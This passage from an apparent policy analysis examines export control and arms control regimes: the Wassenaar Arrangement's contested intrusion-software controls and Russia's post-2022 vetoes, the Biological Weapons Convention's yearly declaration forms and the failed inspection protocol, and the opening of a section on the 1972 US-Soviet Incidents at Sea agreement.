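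CoCom's stronger veto did not stop cheating. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union machine tools and controls that could make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba Machine got its export licence by describing the tools falsely, and CoCom's members could veto only the sales they knew about.

China has never belonged to either body. It applied to join Wassenaar in the 2000s, but the application stalled because members worried about what China was exporting and to whom, and Beijing then lost interest, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). So China has no Wassenaar commitments to break. It has its own export controls, which since 2023 have covered gallium, germanium, graphite and advanced drones, and it alone decides what they cover. Israel is also outside Wassenaar, although it has copied much of Wassenaar's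 list into its law. Israel's absence mattered a great deal for the most contested entry ever added to that list.

### A definition that caught the wrong people

After the Arab uprisings of 2011, journalists and campaigners found that Western companies, including Gamma International, Amesys and Hacking Team, had supplied surveillance technology to governments that used it against their critics. In December 2013 Wassenaar's members added two kinds of surveillance technology to the dual-use list: equipment for monitoring internet traffic in bulk, which few people objected to, and technology related to "intrusion software".

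Members defined intrusion software by what it does. It must be specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's built-in protections. It must also extract or alter data, or change the way a program normally runs so that the device carries out instructions from outside.

Under the controls the members agreed, companies needed a licence to export systems, equipment or software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, such as the console from which a police force runs its spyware. They also needed one to export technology for developing intrusion software. In export law, "technology" means know-how, including notes, diagrams and training. The members did not control intrusion software itself, so someone who crossed a border with an infected phone was not treated as exporting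 spyware.

Suppose a security researcher in Munich discovers that a malformed picture can make a popular phone run her code. To prove it, she writes a short program, known as an exploit. It meets the definition of intrusion software because it gets past the phone's protections and changes how a program runs. She can send the exploit abroad freely. But her notes on how to build it are technology for developing intrusion software, and emailing them to the manufacturer in California, which needs them to fix the phone, is an export. Export controls do not apply to information in the public domain, so she could post the notes on an open website without asking permission, even though criminals would read them too.

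Security testing had a similar problem. Companies hire testers to break into their networks with permission, and the testers use commercial software that generates and delivers exploits. The 2013 text described how spyware works, which is also how much defensive software works, and did not mention permission. *Regulating Commercial Spyware Through Export Controls* (Korzak, 2025) observes that it proved hard to write a workable definition that separated the two.

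The Wassenaar drafters left intent out of their text, which made it easier to check than the 2015 pledge, where a violation depended on intent. But the text also covered people who were trying to make phones safer. The phrase "specially designed" was the closest the drafters came to a test of purpose, and it can leave dangerous things uncontrolled. A general-purpose AI model that writes good exploits would probably fall outside the control, because nobody designed it specially for that.

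### Eight years to American law

The EU put the 2013 entries into its common list by the start of 2015. In May 2015 the US Department of Commerce published a draft rule to do the same. It would have required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. US law also counts telling a foreign colleague about controlled technology as an export, even if both work in the same US office. Google warned that it might need thousands or tens of thousands of licences.

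Security researchers, software companies and non-governmental organizations criticized the draft as too broad, and Korzak reports that the government abandoned it the same year. The government then went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate an entry it had already accepted.

The EU applied the same Wassenaar text without a comparable revolt, which suggests that the American draft made things worse. But the lack of a revolt doesn't show that the text was sound. European governments had other reasons to go ahead, since several of the companies that had sold spyware to repressive governments were European, and the debate there was mostly about how much weight human rights should have in licensing. If some European researchers quietly stopped reporting flaws to foreign companies, there would be little evidence of it. The other members also eventually agreed to change the text, which they would have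 had little reason to do if the American draft had been the only problem.

The member states amended the text in 2016 and 2017. The most important change exempted know-how exchanged for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". Vulnerability disclosure covers reporting a flaw to those responsible for fixing it, or analysing it with them. Cyber incident response covers sharing details of an attack with those dealing with it. The researcher in Munich can now send her notes to the manufacturer, but she still needs a licence to sell them to a foreign broker who supplies spyware companies. The control thus depends on purpose again, and an official can check that purpose by asking who received the notes and what they were responsible for.

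The exemptions did not cover the testers' commercial tools. In October 2021, the United States finally brought the amended controls into American law with a rule that included an exception for most of these tools. The exception let companies ship them to most countries without applying for a license, with tighter conditions for certain governments and their agents.

The United States added the entry to its regulations eight years after members agreed on it in Vienna. Correcting the entry also required consensus, so any member could have blocked the exemptions in 2017, but none did. If the same flaw had been discovered in 2023, Russia could have blocked the correction or asked for something in return for agreeing to it.

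### Did spyware sales fall?

Nobody knows how many sales the control prevented. Korzak argues that finding out would require collecting and comparing each country's applications, approvals and refusals. Even then, the figures would miss companies that did not apply and sales that exporters abandoned because a refusal seemed likely.

The indirect evidence mostly suggests a small effect. In 2021 the Pegasus Project, an investigation by a group of news organizations, reported on the use of spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Several EU governments appeared to be among the users, and in 2023 a European Parliament committee concluded that some of them had used it in breach of EU law.

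Little of this would have violated the Wassenaar control even if everyone had applied it perfectly. Wassenaar covers exports and does not restrict what a government does with software it already has. When an Israeli company sells to an EU government, the exporter is in a country outside Wassenaar and the buyer does not need an export licence. Israel's controls on intrusion software are weaker than the 2013 text. A company in a stricter country can also move its offices to a more lenient one, which some observers call "jurisdictional arbitrage".

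The licensing rules did have some effect inside the EU. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group, whose spyware Gamma International had once sold, with supplying the spyware to Turkey without a licence. By then the company was insolvent. One prosecution a decade after the listing is a small result, but the charge depended on the licence requirement that the listing had created.

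The US government later imposed sanctions on spyware companies and refused visas to people in the business. These steps apply to firms wherever they are based, so if the spyware trade shrinks, it will be hard to attribute the decline to the 2013 control.

### What Russia blocked

At the end of 2021, Wassenaar's members agreed to control some software for designing advanced chips. CSIS finds it unclear why Russia did not block the decision. The simplest explanation is that Russia had not yet invaded Ukraine. After the invasion in February 2022, the United States led a coalition that cut off Russia's access to advanced technology, and Wassenaar's members stopped agreeing on new entries for the most sensitive technologies.

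Because the meetings are confidential, outsiders learned about the vetoes slowly. The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) said only that Russia was "reported" to have blocked important controls, relying on US Senate testimony by Kevin Wolf, an American export control expert. The Commission was more direct by September 2025, when its *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) attributed the small number of changes in 2024 to Russia's behaviour. SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a chapter of its 2026 yearbook, also attributes the failure of several proposals to a Russian veto. These are all Western accounts. But the Commission hears from 26 governments that sit in the meetings, and EU member states later adopted the missing controls themselves, which they would be unlikely to do if they had been the ones objecting.

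There is no official list of the items Russia blocked. The best guide is the items the EU later began controlling without Wassenaar's agreement. These include quantum computers and the cooling systems they need, equipment for making and testing chips, advanced computing chips, and machines for 3D printing in metal and other materials.

Observers can only guess at Russia's motives. CSIS suggests that Russia uses its seat to ensure that the arrangement "is not directed against it" and to protect its economic interests. Its vetoes could keep the other members from agreeing on what to withhold from all other countries, including those through which Russia buys, though they could not have restored its access to technology that sanctions had already denied it.

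### Wassenaar minus one

The other members could not expel Russia, because the arrangement has no procedure for expulsion and creating one would need Russia's vote. So the willing governments finished drafting the blocked entries among themselves, and each adopted them as national law. People in the field call this "Wassenaar minus one".

France acted in February 2024, Britain in March, Canada in June and Italy in July. The United States followed on 6 September with controls on quantum computing, chip-making equipment and 3D printing. It also created a licence exception that gave other governments a reason to adopt similar controls. A company can export any of 24 listed technologies without applying for a licence if the buyer's country has an equivalent control on that technology. Japan, Australia and nine European countries initially qualified for at least some of the technologies.

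Wassenaar itself offered no such incentive, since a member that ignored a new control-list entry kept all the benefits of membership. Under the American exception, if a government does not adopt the control on quantum computers, for example, its laboratories must wait for US licences. The exception is reciprocal and applies to each technology separately, so a country that is slow to adopt controls on chip equipment loses easy access only to that equipment.

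Its weakness was that the controls differed from country to country. Covington's *US Implements Plurilateral Export Controls Framework and Additional Controls* (2024) notes that the US government needed a new structure for its own list because of these differences. The EU had a worse problem, since goods generally move freely between its members. If Spain controls a machine and a neighbouring country doesn't, a dealer can ship it to the neighbour and export it from there. EU law allows but does not require a member state to apply another's national list. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) reports that the Commission was still publishing a collection of these lists in July 2026.

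The obvious remedy was to add the blocked items to the EU's common list, but the law restricted what the Commission could add. Except for surveillance technology, it could add items only to match commitments that member states had accepted in Wassenaar and similar bodies, and Russia was preventing Wassenaar from adopting new commitments.

The EU's solution was to read "commitments" broadly. On 23 May 2025 its member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", to control additional items. Cyprus is an EU state but not a member of Wassenaar, so that description does not fit every member state. On 8 September the Commission added the items to the common list. *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (Covington, 2026) notes that Wassenaar's own lists still did not contain them. The Parliament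 and the national governments could have objected, but the new list took effect on 15 November.

This was the first time the common list had included items that the international groups had not agreed on, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. The Commission numbered them in a separate "500 series", so exporters can distinguish them from controls agreed through Wassenaar. Britain introduced similar entries a month later, as Pillsbury's *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025) had said it would.

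By the end of 2025, at least 32 of Wassenaar's 42 members had their own controls on some of the blocked technologies. They included the 26 EU states in Wassenaar, Britain, Norway, the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia. If Wassenaar had required only a three-quarters majority, the proposals would probably have passed.

The veto therefore delayed the controls and made them less uniform, but the countries that wanted them still adopted them. For the EU the delay was about three years, counting from the first plenary after the invasion to the common list of 2025. A difficult entry could take at least that long before the war. The workaround is less effective for countries that would have adopted a Wassenaar entry out of habit but do not want to join an American or European scheme. India and Turkey, for example, are Wassenaar members that have no duty to copy the 500 series.

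### The 2025 plenary and after

Wassenaar's members met in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025 and agreed on changes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) lists updated or clarified entries for lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, and ceramic composites. Members also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. These updates are useful, and they show that Russia does not block every change. The statement does not mention quantum computers or chips.

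The EU made its workaround routine in 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reports that on 14 September the Commission announced another update, which combined changes agreed at Wassenaar with commitments made only by EU members. The EU-only additions included equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chip-making. In its July *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), the Commission had already asked to keep its power to amend the list for another five years.

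Russia is no longer the only member making cooperation difficult. In March 2025 the US Department of Commerce reportedly restricted its staff's travel to Wassenaar meetings. If American experts stay at home, there will be fewer good proposals, and Russia can still veto those. SIPRI adds that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, while China has used its own controls to answer US tariffs and to punish Japan. It is hard to persuade other members that a control serves common security if a government will trade it away for a tariff cut.

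### Breaking a promise and refusing a new one

Russia's vetoes do not violate the Wassenaar Arrangement, although people often describe the arrangement as failing. Its members agreed to decide by consensus, which gives each of them the right to block a proposal. Russia may well have broken other undertakings, such as those about where its weapons go, but the items missing from the control list are not evidence of that. The governments that imposed their own controls on the blocked items did not break the arrangement either, since each member may control more than the list requires.

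The American delay over intrusion software comes much closer to a failure to comply. The United States accepted the control in 2013 but did not add it to its own law until 2021. The arrangement leaves implementation to each government and sets no deadline, which makes non-compliance almost impossible to define. But by taking eight years to implement a control it had accepted, the United States plainly did not do what the other governments expected.

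This episode fits the view of Abram Chayes and his colleagues, who preferred consultation to punishment, better than it fits their critics' view. The 2013 text was poor, and American companies and researchers would not accept it. Further negotiation, with no threats against Washington, produced a version that the United States could apply. Neither view explains the veto problem very well, because both concern why states keep or break existing promises, and Russia was refusing to make new ones.

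Compliance with the rest of the list is hard to observe, because the public sees little of what members report to each other. It is probably high, at least in the sense that most members have copied the list into their law. But the promise is also fairly shallow in the sense Downs and his co-authors meant, because each government still decides every licence for itself.

Evidence from Ukraine shows how much can get past governments that do much more than Wassenaar requires. In October 2025 President Zelensky said that Russia had used 549 weapons in one night, containing nearly 103,000 foreign-made components. The parts came from the United States, Germany, Japan and other countries with sanctions on Russia, as well as from China. WorldECR reports that such parts travel through intermediaries in places such as Hong Kong, the United Arab Emirates and Turkey. Many are ordinary electronics that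 no Wassenaar list covers, so this is mainly a failure of sanctions. But it means that even an up-to-date list would not have kept every listed item from reaching prohibited buyers.

### What the members got from consensus

The best argument for keeping Wassenaar is that many laws depend on its list. Taiwan, Singapore and Israel have adopted similar controls without being members. Molnár (2026), in *General Debate Statement*, calls the lists "not only a global standard but a public good". He heads Wassenaar's secretariat and has an interest in defending them, but the "Wassenaar minus one" workaround supports his claim because it relied on the arrangement. The willing governments took their blocked entries from proposals that members had already discussed in Wassenaar, and the Commission could put those entries into EU law only because its member states belonged to Wassenaar.

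In the early 2020s Alan Estevez, then the senior US official for export controls, suggested creating a new body that would not have to work by consensus. By mid-2026 no such body had replaced Wassenaar. European governments worried that China would see a new body as aimed at it, and many countries would have had to rewrite laws that refer to the Wassenaar list.

Defenders also argue that consensus persuades rivals to join and stay. This argument has some merit. India long distrusted the export control groups as a way to deny it technology, but it joined Wassenaar in 2017, with a veto. Russia would have had little reason to join in 1996 if the Western majority could have outvoted it on every item.

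It is less clear how the other members now benefit from Russia's membership. Russia remains committed to the entries it accepted before 2022, but outsiders cannot tell how strictly it applies them. One reason to keep Russia in is that expelling it, if that were possible, might drive out other members who feared being next.

Consensus among rivals has worked best when they feared the same people. In 2003 Wassenaar's members, including Russia and the United States, agreed on strict conditions for exporting shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Neither government wanted terrorists to shoot down its airliners. Since 2022, however, Russia has blocked controls on technologies that the other members wanted to restrict partly because they feared what states like Russia would do with them.

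## Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention also runs on consensus, and in more than fifty years its members have never agreed on a way to check whether any of them is cheating. They have agreed only that each government should send the others a set of forms by 15 April each year, describing its laboratories, disease outbreaks and past weapons programmes. More governments do this than ever before, but few people read the forms. The Soviet Union filed its forms while it was running the largest biological weapons programme in history.

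### A ban without inspectors

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the convention opened for signature. His advisers had concluded that the weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that poorer countries might adopt them as a cheap substitute for one. The United States therefore gave up almost nothing by joining the treaty. In the terms used by Downs and his co-authors, the treaty was a shallow promise for the United States and a deep one for the Soviet Union, which had a biological weapons programme and intended to keep it.

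The Soviet Union had refused for decades to admit foreign inspectors, and Western governments did not insist. They doubted that inspectors could detect violations, since the same equipment can serve a vaccine plant or a weapons programme. They also thought biological weapons had too little military value to justify a long fight over inspection, and that a ban they could not verify was better than none.

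The convention bans biological weapons by purpose, a rule specialists call the general purpose criterion. Members may hold any germ or toxin, but only for peaceful or protective work and only in types and amounts that fit that work. Unlike Wassenaar's members, who have to keep adding machines to their list, the convention's members have never had to update their ban. It covers even undiscovered germs, as CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) points out. The ban shares a weakness with the 2015 pledge, because an outsider who has found a laboratory still has to find out what it is for.

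A member of the convention that suspects another of violating it can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council. The Soviet Union, like the other permanent members of the Council, could veto an investigation. No government complained to the Council until 2022, when Russia, after invading Ukraine, alleged that the United States was backing biological weapons work in Ukrainian laboratories. The United States and Ukraine denied it. Russia asked the Council to investigate, but only China voted with it.

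When members met for their second review conference in September 1986, they had been accusing each other of violating the treaty for years. In 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory. American officials suspected an accident at a weapons plant, while Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States also accused the Soviet Union of supplying toxins for attacks in Laos and Cambodia, based on evidence that several scientists later identified as bee droppings. Governments had no routine way to settle whether such suspicions were correct.

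The members agreed to exchange information every year "to prevent or reduce the occurrence of ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". Mikhail Gorbachev's new government was more willing than its predecessors to talk about openness. The information would be submitted on forms, which, unlike a treaty amendment, did not need any parliament's approval.

### Six forms and a cover sheet

Experts drew up the first declaration forms in 1987. In 1991 member states expanded them to cover biodefence programmes, laws, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. In 2011 they dropped a form on contacts between scientists and trimmed some others. The forms have not changed since, so governments in the 2020s still report their biological work on forms that mostly date from 1991.

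Form A is probably the most useful. In its first part, members list their highest-containment laboratories, the sealed rooms where scientists handle the most dangerous germs, and state whether the defence ministry funds any of the work. In the second part, they describe their biological defence programmes, including sites, funding, floor space and staff numbers. A reader cannot tell from this whether the work is really defensive, but she may notice that a laboratory she knows from scientific journals or satellite photographs is missing, or that a site has doubled its staff in three years without changing its stated purpose.

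Form A covers much less of the field than it once did. Several experts told Shearer and colleagues that scientists do a lot of work on dangerous germs in lower-containment laboratories, which governments may leave off the form. Universities and companies now do research that once required a large state programme. A small team can do work that once needed a big building, so floor space and staff numbers are weaker signs of a laboratory's importance.

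Members use Form B to report outbreaks of disease that depart from the normal pattern. The Sverdlovsk outbreak would have belonged on it. Doctors' networks and journalists now report most outbreaks within days, so a form that arrives the following April seldom contains news. Omissions can still be informative, because a government that leaves out a well-known outbreak either filled in the form carelessly or does not want to discuss the outbreak.

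Form C covers scientific publications. If a hundred scientists at a biodefence laboratory publish nothing, other governments may wonder what they are doing, although anyone with access to a journal database can now check for publications without the form. Members list their laws and regulations on Form E. Readers can tell from it whether a country could prosecute someone for making a biological weapon, but not whether it enforces the law. Some interviewees would have preferred to read how governments apply their laws.

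On Form F, members declare any offensive or defensive programme they have had since 1946, so it is the only form on which a government might have to admit that it broke the treaty. An honest answer shows other governments which institutes to ask about, and even a dishonest one gives them a signed statement to compare later with evidence from defectors and archives.

Form G lists the factories that make human vaccines. It was originally a guide to factories that a government could convert to weapons work. Vaccine makers now use different processes and spread production over several countries, so the list is a poorer guide to any one government's capacity for weapons work.

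A cover sheet lets a government tick "Nothing to declare" or "Nothing new to declare" for each form. This saves a small country a lot of work, but a reader cannot distinguish a government that has no laboratories to declare from one that did not look for them. Daniel Feakes, who runs the convention's secretariat, told members in August 2025 that governments fill in the cover sheet in different ways, and reminded them that the forms were not designed to assess compliance (United Nations, 2025, meeting transcript).

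### More filers

For more than three decades, most members did not file a declaration; 2021 was the first year in which more than half did. The number of declarations passed one hundred in 2023 and reached 113 in 2024, about 60 percent of the members, according to CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025). By 12 September 2025, 108 members had filed for that year, and the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) predicted another record.

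The number of members that have never sent a declaration fell from 62 in 2020 to 35 by August 2025. More governments also met the April deadline, with 67 doing so in 2025 compared with 39 in 2020. Sixty-three members filed every year from 2020 to 2025.

Since 2022 the secretariat has held 55 training events on the forms for people from 145 member states, which probably helped increase the number of declarations. Training cannot explain the whole increase, because the number has been rising since 2017. Filing has also become easier. Japan has promoted a step-by-step approach in which a state filing for the first time sends one form and adds others in later years. This is sensible, but it allows the number of declarations to grow faster than the amount of information in them.

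Governments that do not file declarations mostly give practical reasons. They have to identify the relevant laboratories and then get answers from several ministries, universities and companies, often without any legal power to demand them. The same two or three officials may also be writing similar reports for the World Health Organization and for a UN committee on weapons of mass destruction. Staff also move on quickly. In late 2024, the secretariat surveyed about 60 of the officials responsible for the convention in their countries. It found that 42 percent had worked on declarations for only one or two years, and about half wanted help. Other governments regard the forms as voluntary, or doubt that the result is worth the effort.

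The first declaration takes the most work, since officials can update it in later years. Of the 128 members that had filed at least once by 2020, 88 went on to file in at least half of the following years. Helping a government with its first declaration may therefore lead to many more. But governments that chose to start on their own may have been keener than those that start after a workshop, so the newcomers of the 2020s may not file as regularly.

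The practical reasons for not filing are hard to assess because they come largely from people whose governments do file. Shearer and colleagues held 37 interviews with 53 people from 24 countries, 38 from national delegations and 15 independent experts. Of the 23 interviews with delegations, 17 were with countries that filed regularly and only two were with countries that had filed little or nothing. No interviewee said that a government had not filed because it had something to hide, but interviewees would have been unlikely to say so even if it were true.

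### Few readers

Many of the people Shearer and colleagues interviewed worried that declarations were inaccurate or incomplete. Several thought that members share only what they want to, and seldom anything outsiders could not learn elsewhere. Some suspected particular governments of lying. Others gave innocent explanations, such as a mistranslated term, an official who did not know about a laboratory, or disagreement between countries over what counts as biodefence. No one is responsible for asking governments to explain gaps, so readers usually cannot tell whether a false or missing entry is deliberate.

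Most declarations are closed to the public. Members can read all of them, but each government decides whether anyone else can read its own. In 2023, 31 of the 104 declarations that Shearer and colleagues counted were public, and in 2025 the share was about 35 percent. Some governments keep their declarations closed even though they publish similar or more sensitive information elsewhere. Others may not know theirs are closed, because an official chose that setting years ago and nobody has checked it since. University researchers and campaigners, who have the time and interest to study the forms, therefore cannot see most of them.

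The governments with access to the declarations rarely read them. In the secretariat's survey, 29 percent of officials never read other countries' declarations and another 30 percent hardly ever did. Only 7 percent, about four people, read them regularly. The survey covered officials whose job is to write declarations, and intelligence analysts in a few capitals may well read more. Still, most members evidently do not use the information they have asked one another for.

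Language is part of the problem, because governments may file in any of the UN's six official languages and the secretariat does not translate the text. One estimate put the cost of translating everything by hand at about a million dollars a year, nearly half of the convention's budget. Since 2024 the secretariat's website has offered machine translation, but only for public declarations, because the software belongs to an outside company. The secretariat counts the declarations and passes them on, but it has neither the staff nor the authority to analyse them.

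If nobody reads the forms, officials have no reason to spend a month improving them, and without that work the forms aren't worth reading. In the same survey, 77 percent of respondents saw value in discussing declarations together. Shearer and colleagues found similar interest, but also a fear that questions would feel like an audit and drive some governments away.

### The Soviet Union filed too

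The Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972. Within about two years its leaders founded Biopreparat, a network of institutes that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise and worked on weapons alongside the army. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people. It was still running when Soviet diplomats joined the consensus in favour of yearly declarations in 1986. They began filing in 1987, with the programme still under way, and their declarations did not mention weapons.

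Western intelligence agencies suspected a Soviet programme, and in the 1980s the United States publicly accused Moscow of breaking the treaty. But the agencies had little idea how large the programme was until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. The American and British governments then pressed Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 their experts toured several sites. Their hosts denied having a weapons programme, but the visitors left convinced that they had seen one.

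In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak, and he ordered the offensive work to stop. That year Russia also filed the new form on past programmes, in which it admitted to an offensive programme that had lasted until March 1992. American and British officials considered the account badly incomplete, especially on production and the role of the civilian institutes. The three governments agreed to visit one another's sites, but the visits ended within a few years, before Western experts had entered the main Russian military laboratories.

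The US State Department has long complained that Russia has not shown what became of the Soviet biological weapons programme. Since 2021 it has accused Russia of running an active offensive programme, which Russia denies.

The Soviet Union participated fully in the declarations while committing the largest violation in the treaty's history, and it expanded its weapons programme after signing. A government that files every year may therefore be honest, or it may have decided that a false declaration attracts less attention than a missing one. Even if every member had filed in 1988, the Soviet violation would have continued.

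It is harder to judge whether the false forms made things worse, but they seem mostly to have had no effect. There is little sign that they led other governments to trust Moscow, as Washington kept up its accusations after the first declarations arrived. Other governments learned about the programme from a defector and then from visits.

### What the forms are good for

The strongest evidence for openness also comes from the Soviet programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who later moved to the United States, wrote that for years he had believed the Americans were secretly doing the same work. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured American sites and found no weapons programme. If other Soviet officials shared his belief, part of the programme rested on a mistake that better information might have corrected. But Alibek needed a visit to be convinced, and he is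 unlikely to have believed an American declaration, given what he knew about the Soviet ones.

The forms are more useful to the governments that fill them in. To list a country's laboratories, an official must first find them, which may mean calling the agriculture ministry, the army's medical service and a university. Many delegations told Shearer and colleagues that this work had shown them what research was going on in their own country and where their laws had gaps. It also gives ministries that rarely discuss biological weapons with each other a reason to do so every year. Poorer countries also use the forms to show what help they need, and richer ones use them to find countries they could help.

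The declarations don't prove compliance, but they modestly support it. Every member has promised to stop people on its territory from making biological weapons, and a government can't keep that promise if it doesn't know where its laboratories are. About half of the officials in the secretariat's survey spent two weeks or more on their declaration each year, which is a burden for a small ministry but takes far fewer resources than an inspection system would.

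The forms also give other governments a baseline for questions. A diplomat who is worried about a laboratory can ask why this year's list is shorter than last year's, rather than having to begin with an accusation. American officials have used Russia's 1992 form this way for three decades. They have not received satisfactory answers, but they can point to specific omissions in a document that Russia signed. Such cases seem rare. Only a few delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they had followed up on another member's form.

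Members also use the forms to pursue disputes with each other. Russia wants to add plants that make animal vaccines and military biological work that a country carries out abroad. The second addition would cover American support for laboratories in former Soviet states. One interviewee would have liked the information in principle but could not take the proposal seriously, because of Russia's apparent motives and the risk that it would use the answers for disinformation. Others feared the change would make ordinary scientific aid look sinister.

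### The inspection protocol

In 1991, members widened the forms and asked a group of experts whether inspection was feasible. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chair, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required members to declare their main biodefence sites, their high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. A new organization would have sent teams to a random selection of these sites, asked governments to explain doubtful declarations, and investigated suspected breaches when a member requested it.

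On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not accept the draft protocol and that rewriting it would not help. He argued that inspectors would probably not catch a cheat, because a weapons programme can look much like legitimate work, and that the inspectors might expose American biodefence secrets and drug companies' trade secrets. American officials also feared that other countries would use the protocol to attack Western export controls on biological equipment.

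Supporters of the draft, including the European Union, replied that inspections would be useful even if they weren't certain to catch a violator. A government planning to break the treaty would have to keep its false declarations consistent every year, knowing that inspectors might visit. Chemical companies had received inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997 without losing their secrets, and the biological draft also let the host limit what inspectors saw. Some critics added that American negotiators had spent years weakening the draft and were partly responsible for its flaws.

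Mahley's argument about detection holds against random visits, since a team that visits only declared sites will not find an undeclared one. It is weaker against investigations on request. In 1991, Western experts toured sites they already suspected, largely thanks to Pasechnik, and they learned more from one guided tour than from four years of forms. Inspectors seem to do best when someone has told them where to look, and the draft would have allowed for that.

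In September 2001 The New York Times revealed several secret American projects to study how an enemy might make biological weapons. Officials said the projects were defensive and legal, but the United States had left them out of its yearly declarations, even though it had complained more loudly than any other country about false Soviet ones. Officials also told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret had been a significant reason for rejecting the protocol.

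The other delegations could not adopt the protocol without the United States because they worked by consensus. Some may not have minded, since China, Iran, Pakistan and Russia objected to parts of the text, and the US refusal meant they never had to say whether they would accept the whole. That December, on the last day of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

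### The Working Group

Members did not seriously take up verification again until December 2022, when a review conference created a Working Group to strengthen the convention. The group was to cover seven subjects, including the forms, compliance, scientific advice and help for poorer members. Members gave it 60 days of meetings over four years and urged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible.

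For two years delegations mostly exchanged views, until the chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, circulated a single draft covering all seven subjects in July 2025. They discussed it in August and again in December, when the session closed without a final report, according to Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events bulletins. Three days later the members opened their annual meeting and could not agree even on its programme of work or rules of procedure. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that the meeting, planned for three days, closed on the first. Delegates used the remaining time to keep negotiating Meyer's draft.

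Delegations made faster progress in 2026. They had agreed on about 60 percent of the text at the start of their February meeting, 75 percent by its end, and 93.5 percent by the end of August. These figures overstate the progress, because they include passages that delegations had accepted only in informal talks, and because any delegation may withdraw its agreement to a paragraph if the whole document fails. The remaining few percent contain most of the political disputes. One is whether the new bodies must work by consensus, which would let a single member stop them after they had been set up. Another concerns exports. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes a long quarrel between states that want easier access to biological materials and technology and states that want to keep the right to refuse a sale.

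CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected to the draft's general direction. The United States also resisted language on fair geographical and gender representation among the scientific advisers, and it opposed letting non-member donors, such as the EU, pay into a fund for poorer countries.

Delegations agree that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another working group to discuss verification. If the present group succeeds, its main result on verification after four years will therefore be an agreement to continue the discussion. Some delegations insist that any verification measure must be legally binding. Others would also try voluntary steps, such as inviting foreign experts to visit a laboratory, which those who insist on binding measures regard as a distraction. The United States wants to limit the discussion to the bans on having weapons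 and the duty to destroy them, while many others want to verify more of the treaty.

Delegations agreed on the passage about the forms on 21 August 2026. The last obstacle was how to treat proposals for new forms, such as Russia's, alongside proposals for voluntary measures. Iran and the United States both asked for more time at lunchtime, and delegations accepted a revised version that afternoon. The 2025 draft had proposed training for officials, support for the step-by-step approach, a better website and a process for reviewing the forms. Such measures would probably raise the number of declarations further, but they would do less to address the shortage of readers and would not stop a government from submitting false declarations.

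The group's last scheduled session opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026, leaving delegates five days to reach an agreement. UN secretary-general António Guterres told them in a video message that the convention still provided no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, had warned them in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates were already asking whether to move the work to the Geneva Protocol of 1925, an older treaty that bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession.

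## Agreements that held, and a copy that did not

The 2015 pledge, the Wassenaar Arrangement and the BWC declarations all lack inspectors, and none specifies a penalty for a breach. These three troubled cases can't show that inspectors and penalties would have made them work, because agreements that governments kept may have lacked the same things. If one promise held without inspectors, the lack of inspectors alone can't explain why another failed.

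Two legally binding agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union can be compared with the troubled cases. One, from 1972, restrained the two navies at sea, and the other, from 1987, abolished a class of missiles. Both are famous because they worked, so they are no more a random sample than the troubled cases are. That makes a third case useful, in which the United States and China copied most of the 1972 agreement, starting in 1998, with worse results.

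### Rules for rival navies

In the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed each other and bumped each other on purpose, aircraft flew low over decks, and both navies staged mock attacks. In May 1968, a Soviet bomber made several close passes at the carrier USS Essex and then crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing the bomber's whole crew, according to Pedrozo (2012), in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*.

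The United States had proposed talks that March, but the Soviet Union did not accept until November 1970. Redden and Saunders (2012), in *Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions*, think the main motive on both sides was probably fear that a collision could escalate, in the worst case to nuclear war. A Soviet interpreter said privately that the admirals also worried about young captains who lacked the maturity or skill to handle a ship near American ships.

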